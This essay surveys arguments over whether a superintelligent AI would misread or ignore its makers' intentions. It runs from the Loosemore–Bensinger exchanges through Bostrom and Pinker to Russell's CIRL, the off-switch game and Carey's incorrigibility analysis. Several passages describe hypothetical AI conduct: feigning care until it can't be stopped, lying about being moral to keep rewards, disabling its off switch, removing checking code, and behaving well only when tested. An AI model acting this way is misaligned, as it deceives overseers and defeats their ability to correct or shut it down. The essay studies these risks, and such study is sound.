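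Loosemore points out that nobody has built a logical AI with human-level general intelligence, whereas there are about seven billion people, whom he considers swarm relaxation systems. If he is right about how human minds work, people are good evidence that such a system can be intelligent, but much weaker evidence that it will be safe, since people have often ignored the screams of others. One commenter complained that Loosemore was using "the single most dangerous brain on the planet" as proof of safety.

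Loosemore replied to critics that thousands of constraints would have to fail at once, and independently, before a swarm system adopted something like the drip plan. To see why independence matters, suppose 11 constraints vote on each plan, and each is wrong about one plan in ten. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about only 3 plans in 10,000. But if all 11 came from the same misleading examples and always go wrong together, the majority will be wrong about one plan in ten, and adding more constraints of the same kind won't help. One commenter in the 2015 thread doubted that the errors would be independent. Loosemore believed they would be, but he accepted that the designers of such a system could have no mathematical guarantee of correct behaviour.

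Another commenter asked what the constraints would train the system to do. People looking at a scene usually settle on one interpretation of the clues because there is something there to see. But people's wishes for the world conflict, and a system could give weight to all of them and still produce a result many people would hate. Loosemore thought this commenter had misunderstood how weak constraints work, but his examples of scenes and words do not show how the method would resolve a conflict between values.

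### The complaint about "intelligence"

Loosemore also accuses his opponents of redefining intelligence. He thinks that anyone defining the word should start with how seven billion people already use it. He complains that Legg and Hutter instead replaced the common meaning with one that lets people call a machine like the drug-dispensing Nanny intelligent. He doesn't object to rigorous definitions, but he thinks they should clarify the everyday meaning and that theirs doesn't.

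This is somewhat unfair to Legg and Hutter, because the work Loosemore cites is their collection of existing definitions. He has a better case against anyone who argues from the definition alone that an unstoppable Nanny could exist, because calling a machine intelligent doesn't show that anyone could build it.

In 2015 a commenter called Vaniver suggested to Loosemore that they split intelligence into cleverness, the ability to find a plan that achieves some result, and wisdom, the ability to work out what a plan leads to and whether that is desirable. Both sides could then agree that the Nanny is unwise, and argue about whether a machine could be extremely clever without being wise. Loosemore answered that he cared whether a machine with this defect could get anything done, and didn't mind what people called it.

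Vaniver's "wisdom" still combines the ability to foresee consequences with the ability to rank outcomes in a way people would accept, and a machine can have one without the other. Poor foresight makes a machine plan badly whatever its goal, but a machine with perfect foresight can plan very well and still rank outcomes in a way that horrifies people. Loosemore's opponents had this second machine in mind, and it doesn't lack instrumental competence.

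### Checking code

Yudkowsky had objected that the machine contains no sensible agent that reads its code and corrects the programmers' mistakes. Loosemore replies that it doesn't need one, because engineers can write checking code, a separate part of the program that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had also thought such a check was a good idea, but had warned that a machine trying to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains.

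Loosemore finds this odd, because a machine that has to consult its programmers before acting should also have to ask them before it rewires their brains. He thinks Yudkowsky has assumed, without saying so, that efficiency outranks every other instruction, including the instruction to consult the programmers. Loosemore says that designers could easily rank efficiency lower, and that Yudkowsky's imaginary machine fails because Yudkowsky designed it to.

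The disagreement depends partly on when the programmers give their approval. Suppose a machine is choosing among three plans and scores each by the average happiness that people report.

| Plan | Happiness reports | Programmers' answer before it starts | Programmers' answer when it is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug everyone except the programmers | 99 | no | no |
| Improve living conditions | 70 | yes | yes |
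| Rewire the programmers, then drug everyone | 100 | no | yes |

A machine that needs the programmers' approval only at the end will rewire them, but one that needs their approval before it starts will improve living conditions. Loosemore is therefore right that the disaster depends on how engineers write the approval check.

Loosemore proposed that the machine first estimate whether a plan would force anyone to do anything. If so, it would ask a sample of people, and at any hint of an objection it would ask everybody on Earth. If even one person objected, the checking code would veto the plan. One commenter warned that the machine might still get approval by describing its plans misleadingly, and asked how it would recognise borderline cases of force, such as psychological manipulation. Loosemore expected a swarm system to class manipulation as force without a special rule, because its concept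 of manipulation would be connected to its concepts of deception and harm. The proposal therefore relies on the system having learned those concepts well, and on its motivation using them.

Loosemore did not accept the reply that careless engineers might leave the check out. In another comment, he explained that he was attacking the claim that an AI would go wrong even if its engineers tried to make it favourable to people. He called it a bait-and-switch to defend this claim by saying that they might not use an available fix. A commenter answered that the stories are only illustrations, and that engineers can prevent any particular disaster they have thought of, but there may be many others they haven't. Loosemore responded that his argument covers all of them, since each one requires a machine that fails to take the context into account.

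### Bensinger's reply

Bensinger's essay opens with a man who asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values, with terrible results. The man reasons that the machine can't have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to help him, because then it wouldn't be a superintelligence, and that nobody built it to hate him. He concludes that the disaster is impossible. Bensinger points out that the machine could have understood the wish and not cared about it.

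Bensinger's first point is that an AI could understand human values perfectly and still be indifferent to them. A superintelligence might know what people value better than they do, and its utility function could still rank outcomes by something else.

Bensinger argues that programmers can't simply program the machine to do what people mean, because they have to write the first version, which he calls the seed, before any superintelligence exists. The seed then improves itself in whatever direction its code favours. By the time a later version understands people well enough to know what they meant, it is already pursuing something, and its new understanding won't change what it pursues unless the seed's code provided for that.

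Programmers might try telling the seed to adopt their real values as soon as it is intelligent enough to understand them. But the seed can't yet understand that instruction, so the programmers would have to translate it into criteria the seed can apply. If they got the criteria slightly wrong, the superintelligence would inherit the mistake, even if it knew that its programmers would have written something different had they foreseen the result.

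Bensinger allows that programmers might find code that makes a machine care about their true intentions and rewrite itself to fit them better. But finding that code would itself solve the safety problem, so the possibility of finding it doesn't show that work on the problem is unnecessary.

This is a strong argument against relying on intelligence alone, because it shows that the disposition to act on people's intentions has to come from the design or training. It doesn't show how hard that disposition is to produce, but Bensinger offers several conjectures about the difficulty. The problem of meaning might turn out to be thousands of separate problems, language might even be messier than ethics, and a machine might need to know a great deal about what people value before it could tell what their sentences mean.

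Bensinger also gives reasons to expect powerful AI to arrive before anyone solves the problem. In 2013 far more people were working on making AI capable than on making it safe. Greater ability helps with almost any goal, so even short-sighted developers will want it. It is also easier to reward a machine for completing a task than for giving the right answer to an ethical dilemma. These are predictions about research and engineering, and they could prove false even if he is right about the order of events. A decade later, people still disagreed about how much he and his allies had meant to claim.

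In the 2013 comments, Loosemore complained that the essay had misunderstood him, and denied ever arguing that a machine too stupid to understand "be friendly" would be too stupid to be dangerous. He objected instead to the idea of a machine that is hopeless in one area and brilliant in all the others. It fails to grasp that making people happy involves giving them some say in the matter, but grasps every subtlety it needs to stop them from unplugging it. He thought his opponents had to show that such a machine was possible.

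The revised objection is better because it doesn't assume that telling a machine to be friendly would be enough. But it still treats the drip plan as a failure of understanding, and Bensinger argued that the machine might understand completely.

### Two senses of "error"

An "error" can be a false belief or a goal that the designers regret giving the machine. Loosemore's second and third steps work only if the protest is evidence of a false belief, but it is mainly evidence of a regretted goal.

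Suppose the machine's criterion is the average happiness that people will report over the next 10,000 days, on a scale from 0 to 100. Better living conditions would produce an average of 70. If the machine starts the drip, everyone will be terrified and report 0 on the first day, then report 100 on every later day, for an average of 99.99. That average includes the first day's terror, which lowers it by a hundredth of a point. The machine has also learned that its designers are horrified, and it believes them. It can go ahead without ignoring any evidence or thinking itself infallible.

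A commenter called Furcas gave Loosemore much the same reply in 2015. Furcas agreed that the doctrine of logical infallibility was crazy, but denied that Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser believed in it. Furcas said the machine they describe would update its beliefs when its programmers protested, and would realise that they now considered its goal a mistake. This would make little difference to its actions, because it had never had the goal of doing what they wanted. Another commenter added that a machine can be uncertain about every fact without being uncertain about its final goal. It can revise a subgoal by checking whether it serves the final goal, but it may have nothing higher by which to judge the final goal itself.

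Loosemore replied with an example about a robot gardener whose goal is to pick strawberries. Its planner concludes that it must use a flamethrower, although the robot knows that only smears of charcoal will reach the kitchen, and the people there are shouting at it to stop. This robot does seem stupid, because its plan fails by almost any standard for picking strawberries, including any the robot is likely to have. The drip, however, succeeds by the Nanny's own standard. That difference matters, although Loosemore thought the details of his example didn't. He needs a machine that fails at its own goal, and his opponents had described one that achieves a goal people hate.

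His account of the doctrine also shifted during the discussion. In the paper, the machine insists that its conclusions are correct. In the comments, it can see that its plan is a mistake, but its wiring compels it to proceed. When a commenter pointed out the difference, Loosemore answered that he didn't consider it substantial and had meant something close to the second version. But only the first version produces the contradiction in step 3. In the second, the machine believes it is fallible and has no beliefs that conflict with this. Loosemore says it acts as though it thought its planner was always right, but a soldier who obeys an order he considers foolish also acts as though the order were sound, and he doesn't contradict himself.

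When another commenter asked what he meant by "incoherent", Loosemore made three complaints: the machine has a contradiction at the centre of its design, it does nothing to repair the damage this causes, and nobody explains why it behaves so strangely only when its goal is human happiness. He conceded that some planning mechanisms would produce the crazy behaviour in the stories, but he didn't think a machine with such a mechanism could ever become superintelligent. After this concession, his case depends less on logic and more on how machines develop.

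### A sentence to understand or a quantity to compute

Loosemore can still defend the second step. In his description of logical AI, the machine's goals are statements in the same form as its beliefs. If one of them is "make humans happy", the machine has to work out what "happy" covers before it can plan, and it could get this wrong. It therefore has beliefs about what its goal means, and a protest from the people who wrote the goal is very good evidence about that meaning.

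For example, suppose the machine starts out 90% confident that its makers meant pleasant sensations and gives a 10% chance to their having meant lives that people would choose. If they had meant pleasant sensations, there would be only a 1% chance of the drip plan horrifying them. If they had meant lives that people would choose, the chance would be 90%. The makers are horrified. By the ordinary rules of probability, the machine should now be about 91% confident that they meant lives people would choose:

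(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91.

If this machine stuck to its first interpretation, it would be ignoring evidence, as Loosemore says, and misreading its objective.

The situation is different if the goal is a quantity to compute. One commenter on Loosemore's essay imagined a Nanny whose goal was to make the chemistry of human brains resemble a set of samples as closely as possible. Talking to it about true happiness or human rights could not persuade it that it had misinterpreted this goal, because neither is part of the goal. The commenter thought that giving the quantity a better name wouldn't help either. If programmers called it "programmersSatisfied", the machine would probably ignore the label or take it as a helpful statement of exactly what would satisfy them.

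Both sides blurred this distinction. Loosemore's logical AI has goal statements as well as a utility function, and he doesn't say which prevails if they conflict. Muehlhauser and Helm called their genie "instruction-following", which makes it sound like something that interprets sentences. Muehlhauser also wrote of "motivations of benevolence" in a machine that merely maximised happiness, and a commenter who otherwise opposed Loosemore criticised him for it. Another commenter thought the two sides had different ideas of what a goal is. One side found it obvious that a goal includes a detailed specification, perhaps a petabyte of information about happiness, while the other found it just as obvious that a goal leaves the details for the machine to investigate or for people to fill in.

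Loosemore's argument holds for a machine that acts on its best estimate of what a sentence means, and Bensinger's reply holds for one that maximises a fixed quantity. But intelligence alone doesn't make a machine act on that estimate. A machine could become 91% confident about what its makers meant, store this as a fact about them, and keep acting on the literal reading. The protest changes its plans only if it is designed to act on the intended meaning. As Bensinger said, somebody has to build or train this interpretive reasonableness into the machine.

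A commenter who took Loosemore's side in 2015 argued that fixed goals are a choice of architecture, and that MIRI had not shown why anyone would choose them. People don't keep the same goals all their lives. A machine that improves itself may not be able to keep its goals either, because a less intelligent version would have to predict how a more intelligent one will behave. The commenter accepted that flexible goals have their own dangers, since they might drift towards something like self-preservation.

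Loosemore was more optimistic and expected a logical AI to notice the contradiction in its design, rebuild itself as a swarm system and put the checking code in the safest place it could find. But a machine that maximises a fixed quantity has no contradiction of this kind. If it redesigned itself, it would presumably choose whatever design it expected to raise the quantity, and it would have a reason to remove any checking code that got in the way.

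### Whether the defects would show early

Loosemore's fourth step doesn't depend on the contradiction. He could drop the doctrine of logical infallibility and still argue that a machine capable of the drip plan would have revealed its defect long before it became powerful. He imagines such a machine making other mistakes that would leave it unable to conquer anything. It might mean to make a move in postal chess and instead take the baby out to the compost heap, or mean to cook eggs and instead go to the workshop and use the table saw.

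Many software faults do behave this way. As one commenter pointed out, a program can go wrong by crashing or by printing an endless string of ones, and neither endangers humanity. A fault that damages a machine's reasoning will usually make it worse at everything, including taking over the world. This is good support for Loosemore if the drip plan comes from damaged reasoning.

This is poor support for Loosemore's argument if the plan comes from the wrong final goal. Another commenter told him that such a goal, unlike most errors, doesn't cause other failures along the way. The machine can learn physics, write software and predict people as well as any other, since these skills are useful for its goal too, so it would cook the eggs properly and know where the baby was.

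The wrong goal can also stay hidden because the machine has too few options. Suppose a weak machine can only tell jokes, run errands or repair houses. Repairing houses raises people's happiness reports the most, followed by errands and then jokes, and the designers would rank the three in the same order. The machine will then repair houses whether its goal is to raise the reports or to do what the designers want, and the designers can't find out which goal it has by testing it with these three options. The difference appears only when the machine becomes able to drug people, which would raise the reports the most but which the designers would rank last.

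A 2013 comment under Bensinger's essay describes how training a machine with rewards could fail as the machine becomes more capable. When the machine behaves morally, its makers press a button that gives it a reward. This works as long as the machine can't outwit them. When it is nearly as intelligent as they are, it has a reason to tell them that the training has made it moral, because they will then keep pressing the button. Once it is far more intelligent than they are, it can turn all the matter it can reach into machinery for delivering the reward.

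Loosemore's answer to this kind of story was that engineers should raise an AI from a "baby state" to adulthood, watching for deviations and correcting its motivation as it grew. This would probably catch many problems. The boat that circled a harbour for points, for example, was a very weak system, and its designers could see what it was doing. A machine that had only just become able to deceive people would probably be bad at it, and people might notice.

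The makers would also have to draw the right conclusion from what they saw. The 2013 comment warns against designers who aren't worried that their AI's "mistakes" sometimes need correcting. If they treat each mistake as an isolated bug and train it away, they may remove the visible cases without changing the goal that produced them. To find that goal, they would have to give the machine, while it is still weak, the choices it will have when it is strong, for instance in a simulation, and make sure it couldn't tell them from the real ones.

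## 2014 to 2020: goals as intentions to be inferred

Loosemore and his critics mostly argued about machines whose designers had already chosen the goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to build a machine that starts without knowing its goal and has to learn it from people. His proposal responds to a problem that Bostrom described in 2014 and that the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker considered a confusion.

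### Perverse instantiation

Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that computer languages have no built-in term for happiness. A programmer who wants a machine to pursue happiness has to define it, ultimately in terms of mathematical operations and the contents of computer memory. Bostrom calls one possible failure perverse instantiation, which EA Forum's *Perverse instantiation* defines as satisfying an AI's goals in ways contrary to its programmers' intentions.

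*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises an example in which a machine built to make people smile might work directly on their facial muscles. If the goal is to maximise people's pleasure, Bostrom thinks putting electrodes in their brains would be too inefficient for a superintelligence. It might instead copy their minds into a computer, give the copies the digital equivalent of a drug, and replay one ecstatic minute for ever. Adding a conscience might not help, because a machine whose goal was to avoid pangs of conscience could remove the part of itself that produced them.

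Bostrom imagines a reader objecting that a superintelligence must understand that nobody meant this. He replies that "the AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," but that its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant when they wrote the code for that goal. It would care about what they meant only as a means to something else. For example, it might find out what they meant so that it could pretend to care until they could no longer stop it.

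Bostrom is describing indifference, as in system I, which correctly predicted its designers' horror and drugged everyone anyway. By "intelligence" he means instrumental competence, and by "goal" he means the fixed specification. His wording obscures this a little, because he says the machine's goal is "to make us happy", and most people would say that a machine that replaced them with one-minute recordings had failed to do that. The machine's goal is actually a formula that its programmers labelled happiness, and it succeeds by that formula.

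Bostrom says the idea of a machine whose goal is to do what people meant deserves further exploration, but he warns that people can convince themselves they have found a solution much more easily than they can find one.

### Pinker's two senses of "intelligence"

Pinker set out his objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* adapts the passage. He answers two fears and uses "intelligence" in a different sense in each answer.

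Pinker answers the fear that very intelligent robots would want to take over the world by defining intelligence as "the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal" and calling the goals "extraneous to the intelligence". He had used the same definition in 2015, in his answer to Edge's question about thinking machines. He argues that humans combine reasoning with a desire to dominate because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. A designed machine could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for hungry people. Pinker uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental competence, which puts him very close to the orthogonality thesis.

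Other people fear that a machine would carry out a badly stated goal literally, for example by flooding a town when told to maintain the water level behind a dam. Pinker calls this case self-refuting, along with the paperclips, the dopamine drip and the smiley faces. He argues that they require an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains that still causes havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He says that skill at weighing goals against each other "is intelligence", not an optional extra, and he says the same of "the ability to interpret the intentions of a language user in context". In his view, only a robot in a television comedy would hear "Grab the waiter" and lift the head waiter over its head.

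Pinker's earlier definition of intelligence leaves out all motives, so it doesn't include interpretive reasonableness, the disposition to act on one's interpretation of an instruction. He needs the machine to have that disposition to rule out the flood. He could say that he has kept to one definition, since knowing what people mean often helps to achieve a goal, but this shows only that an intelligent machine would be able to interpret the instruction.

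The point about conflicting goals has a similar gap. If the dam controller's only goal is the water level, it has no conflict to resolve. The townspeople want to survive, but that affects its decision only if someone has made their survival one of its goals, or if drowning them would interfere with the water level. Pinker also changes what he means by "goal". It means something the system wants when he says that goals are extraneous to intelligence, but an instruction that stands for the intended goal when he describes people giving an AI a goal and the AI acting on "its interpretation of that goal". The disaster then looks like a misreading, because an instruction can be misunderstood, but the machine Bostrom had described did not misunderstand anything.

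Pinker has another argument that doesn't depend on the meaning of "intelligence" or "goal". He doubts that people clever enough to build such a machine would give it control of the world without testing it. In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he adds that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the early twentieth century. Governments and engineers learned from accident statistics and made technology safer.

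This is good evidence about technologies that fail often and on a small scale, but weaker evidence about a machine that behaves well in tests because it detects that it is being tested. Engineers also can't collect statistics on an accident that nobody survives. *Superintelligence 12* lists the lack of a second try as one feature of the failures Bostrom had in mind. Whether dangerous AI would first fail in small, visible ways depends on the technology, so Pinker may be right about that even though his argument from the meaning of "intelligence" fails.

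Pinker also quotes Russell's remark that civil engineers just call their work building bridges, not building bridges that don't fall down, and that beneficial AI should likewise just be AI. But bridges stay up because engineers have methods for making sure they do, and Russell thought that AI researchers had been using the wrong method.

### A machine that doesn't know its objective

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell calls the usual way of building AI the standard model. Engineers give a machine an objective, and the machine counts as intelligent to the extent that its actions achieve that objective. This works only if the engineers specify the right objective. Russell would prefer machines whose actions achieve people's objectives. Such a machine would aim only to satisfy human preferences, would be uncertain at first what they were, and would learn about them from human behaviour.

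Russell had already worked on the mathematics with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot infers a person's reward function, meaning what she is trying to achieve, from her behaviour. If the robot adopted that function as its own, it might watch someone get her morning coffee and acquire the goal of drinking coffee itself. The paper instead gives the robot "the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human".

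The resulting model, known as CIRL, is a game with two players, a human and a robot.

1. Nature picks θ, a set of numbers that describes what the human wants. The human sees θ, but the robot knows only how probable each possible θ is.
2. Both players observe the state of the world and act, and each sees what the other has done.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on θ, and the world moves to a new state.
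4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, and the robot revises its probabilities for θ as it watches the human.

For a single decision, the robot picks the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ P(θ | *h*) × R(*a*; θ),

where the sum runs over the possible values of θ, *h* is what the robot has seen the human do, and R(*a*; θ) is how good the action would be for a human with those preferences. This is still expected utility. The difference from the standard model is that the robot must learn about θ, and nobody has to write down θ's true value.

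The human has a reason to teach the robot her preferences, because both players gain when it understands them. In one of the paper's examples, the human can make two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot can then make either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.48 and a staple at 0.52. If she were alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.04. But a robot that infers from this only that she prefers staples, and not by how much, will make 90 staples, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, she loses 0.04 on her own items, but the robot learns that her preferences are nearly balanced and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The robot therefore serves her better if it treats her actions as partly intended to inform it.

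The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a related method called inverse reward design, in which a robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about the one she wanted, taking into account the setting she wrote it for. If she wrote the mug-carrying robot's reward function with an empty office in mind, her failure to mention babies on the floor is no evidence of whether she minds the robot running over them. According to the survey, experiments showed that the method makes reward hacking and bad behaviour from misspecified rewards less likely.

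Yudkowsky had objected that a program contains no sensible agent to reread the code and correct the programmers' mistakes. Inverse reward design partly provides such correction through code that treats another piece of code as fallible.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), also co-written by Russell, applied the same idea to a machine that might resist correction. A robot with a fixed objective usually has a reason to disable its off switch because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

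In the game, a robot considering an action can bypass the human by acting immediately, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but doesn't know what the action is worth to her. As *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game, Nature draws that value at the start, and the human knows it.

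Suppose the robot estimates that the action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 chance of being worth −20. Switching off is worth 0.

| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −20 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| act immediately | 10 | −20 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 |
| switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| wait for the human | 10 (she allows it) | 0 (she switches it off) | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

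Waiting beats acting by 8 because it avoids the harmful cases, and beats switching off by 6 because it keeps the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than either alternative, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The robot has an incentive to keep its off switch because the human's decision whether to press it gives the robot information about the action.

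This depends on the human knowing something. If she tossed a coin to decide whether to press the switch, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. It also depends on what the robot is uncertain about. Bostrom describes a machine built to make exactly one million paperclips that never stops using resources to check its count, because it can't be completely sure the count is right. Being uncertain whether it has reached its goal makes this machine more dangerous. Russell's robot is instead uncertain what its goal requires, and people are its best source of information about that.

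The calculation also shows how a specification can include the intended goal. The designers with the daily happiness forms had coded their machine to maximise reported happiness, so their horror at the drugs had no bearing on its objective. If they had coded it to maximise whatever they wanted, the same horror would have lowered the expected value of the drugs. That specification would also be fixed, but it would refer to the designers' intention.

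However, θ stands for what people prefer, which can differ from what they have just told the robot to do. In the off-switch paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. If the child shouts "stop", the car may understand perfectly and still drive on, because it has good reason to think that stopping would not serve the child. Such a machine treats instructions as evidence about preferences, so it is not interpretively reasonable in every case. Most people would want the car to drive on, but they might be less happy if a machine overrode their own instructions for the same reason.

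### When the robot becomes sure

The robot loses its reason to wait as it becomes certain what the action is worth. In the next table, the action is still worth either +10 or −20, but the probability the robot assigns to +10 varies. In the last column, the human makes the wrong choice 5 per cent of the time.

| Probability of +10 | Act | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who errs 5% of the time |
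|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.90 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

At 0.99, the robot should still wait for a human who never makes mistakes, but it gains only 0.2 by waiting, and a small loss from the delay would cancel that out. If the human errs 5 per cent of the time, the robot does better to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the general result that a robot certain of the human's preferences will defer to her only if she is perfectly rational.

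One reply is that this is how a helpful machine should behave. If the robot is 99 per cent sure and that confidence is justified, the human is more likely to spoil a good plan than to prevent a bad one. The danger comes from an overconfident robot, which will be difficult to correct, so the paper advises designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately. They can't just make it as uncertain as possible, because an underconfident robot is not much use, and it becomes less useful as it has more actions to choose from.

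The paper also notes in a footnote that a robot that knows the human's preferences exactly may still choose something she knows to be disastrous, because it lacks some fact about the world that she has. Such a robot therefore has a reason to consult her, but only if it recognises that she may know something it doesn't.

In the game, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information. The paper acknowledges that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself.

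### When the model is wrong

All these results depend on the robot having a basically correct model of the human. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which MIRI supported, examines what happens if a programmer has made a mistake.

Carey's robot chooses between a safe action, which is always worth 1, and a risky one, which is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The human knows θ and recommends an action. In one case out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign.

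| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, by the faulty formula | 2 | 54 |

The risky action is better under the faulty formula for every value of θ, so the robot takes it even if the human recommends the safe one. The robot loses 50 in the 5 per cent of cases where the formula is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

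An off switch doesn't solve the problem if the robot may decide whether to obey it. The faulty robot expects at least 2 from continuing and 0 from stopping, so it continues. Carey then considers a robot hard-coded to stop when told. This robot does better, with an average of 0.9, because the human can recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else. But if the robot can reach the same reward by a route where the switch doesn't work, the faulty version takes it. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong. Giving it exactly the reward it would have earned by continuing works if the route around the switch slightly lowers its reward, but fails if that route slightly raises it.

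Carey's robot is hard to classify as a case of either misreading or indifference. It has a false picture of what the human wants, which sounds like misreading. But system M, which misread its designers, changed its plans when they told it that it was wrong, and this robot doesn't. Its formula implies that a human who knows θ should always recommend the risky action, so when she recommends the safe one, the robot can only conclude that she has made a mistake. Because the error is in the part of the program that interprets her behaviour, nothing she does can correct it, and in practice this misreading is as resistant to correction as indifference.

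The obvious reply is to make the robot uncertain about its formula as well. Suppose it gives a 10 per cent chance to the sign being wrong, and believes that the human recommends the worse action only once in 200 times. If its formula is right, she will recommend the safe action only by mistake. If the sign is wrong, she will recommend it half the time. When she does recommend it, the robot should be about 92 per cent sure that its formula is wrong:

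(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.005) ≈ 0.92.

The robot would then take the safe action. A modest amount of uncertainty is enough to fix this error, but the programmers have to anticipate where it is needed. Carey argues that the robot would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that no computer can reason over all possible worlds and all possible values. Real systems will need shortcuts, which may also contain mistakes.

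Carey also considers a check that other researchers had proposed. The robot obeys the human for a while, tests how well its model predicts her orders, and defers to her permanently if the predictions are poor. But a robot that treats two different actions, such as shutting down and carrying on, as the same will predict her orders perfectly, so it will pass the check and keep doing the wrong one.

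The theorems hold when the robot's model is right, but people want an off switch for when everything else has gone wrong. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, and a robot with no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks such a system is quite feasible within CIRL, and so does not consider Russell's approach hopeless. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly treats the result as a warning about uncertainty that designers have not specified appropriately.

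A robot can also become uncorrectable without any programming error. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a human and a robot building one of two shapes from four blocks. With two blocks in place, one shape needs a block on top and one at the side, and the other needs both at the side. Suppose the human wants the second shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.2. She puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that she acts as if she were building alone, and someone who wanted the first shape might have started at the side half the time. Its probability for the second shape rises to

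(2 × 0.2) / (1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.33.

That is still below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have put its own at the side, with the same result. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the wrong shape is more than two-thirds, no move she makes can prevent this.

The robot avoids this problem if it assumes that she is trying to teach it. Someone who wanted the first shape would do better to put her block on top, because that would leave no doubt. A block at the side is therefore strong evidence for the second shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result in a limited class of games. In general, the exact calculations are too demanding for a robot to do while it works, even though Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues had greatly reduced them in *An Efficient, Generalized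 Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). That paper also relaxed the assumption that the human is rational.

Assuming that people are teaching a robot has its own risk, because they may not be. Lazarski and Fisac mention earlier work that raised this worry, and answer that such a robot responds more to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate, and so leaves them more control over the outcome.

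### What the design concedes to each side

Russell's robot is a coherent example of the machine that Loosemore wanted. It treats a protest as evidence that its plan is wrong, so it stops. A machine can therefore take its makers' intentions as its goal, because a goal doesn't have to be a fixed quantity like a number of paperclips. Bostrom did not deny this, but the stories about genies and smiley faces can easily leave readers with the impression that it is impossible.

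Russell's robot also comes close to what Pinker expected of an intelligent machine, because understanding people leads it to behave well. As it becomes more capable, it gets better at working out what people want and so, if its model of them is sound, at helping them. A more capable machine built on the standard model instead finds better ways to satisfy a bad formula.

It holds because the designers made the robot's reward the same as the human's. They could keep the part of the program that infers θ and give the robot a different reward, such as the number of happiness reports it collects. The robot would understand people just as well but would use that understanding to collect reports. This is Bensinger's point that somebody has to code the caring, and in CIRL that code would go in the robot's reward.

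Russell's design spares engineers from writing down everything people want, but they still have to specify correctly which preferences are possible, how human behaviour reveals them, and whose behaviour counts. These parts of the program are fixed specifications too, and Carey's plus sign was in one of them.

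## 2021 to 2026: the charge that the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two senses

Russell's robot tries to find out what a person wants, but it never questions whether serving her is worth doing. Müller and Cannon, two philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology, expected a machine with human-like intelligence to be able to question its own goals in this way. In their 2021 paper in the journal *Ratio*, they examine the usual argument that AI poses an existential risk (a risk of human extinction). They conclude that the argument depends on using "intelligence" in two different senses.

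Loosemore and Pinker needed only interpretive reasonableness for their arguments, but Müller and Cannon add the reflective kind. If a machine's makers really want the sand on Boracay counted, a machine with only the interpretive kind will count it, while one that also has the reflective kind might decide the count is pointless and stop.

It might also reject a goal its makers care deeply about. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might accept them. So even if Müller and Cannon are right about intelligence, people can't count on an intelligent machine to do what they want.

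### The two premises

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is realistically possible, and people would not be able to control it.
2. A system with any level of intelligence can have any goal.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

They call the first premise the singularity claim, after the supposed moment when machines overtake people and start improving themselves. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis.

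They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, the kind humans have, because Bostrom defines a superintelligence by comparing it with humans in virtually all domains. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, their name for instrumental competence. They mark the two senses with the subscripts g and i. The first premise is then about superintelligence(g) and the second about intelligence(i), so no conclusion follows from the two together. The mistake is like arguing that no feather is dark because feathers are light and nothing light is dark.

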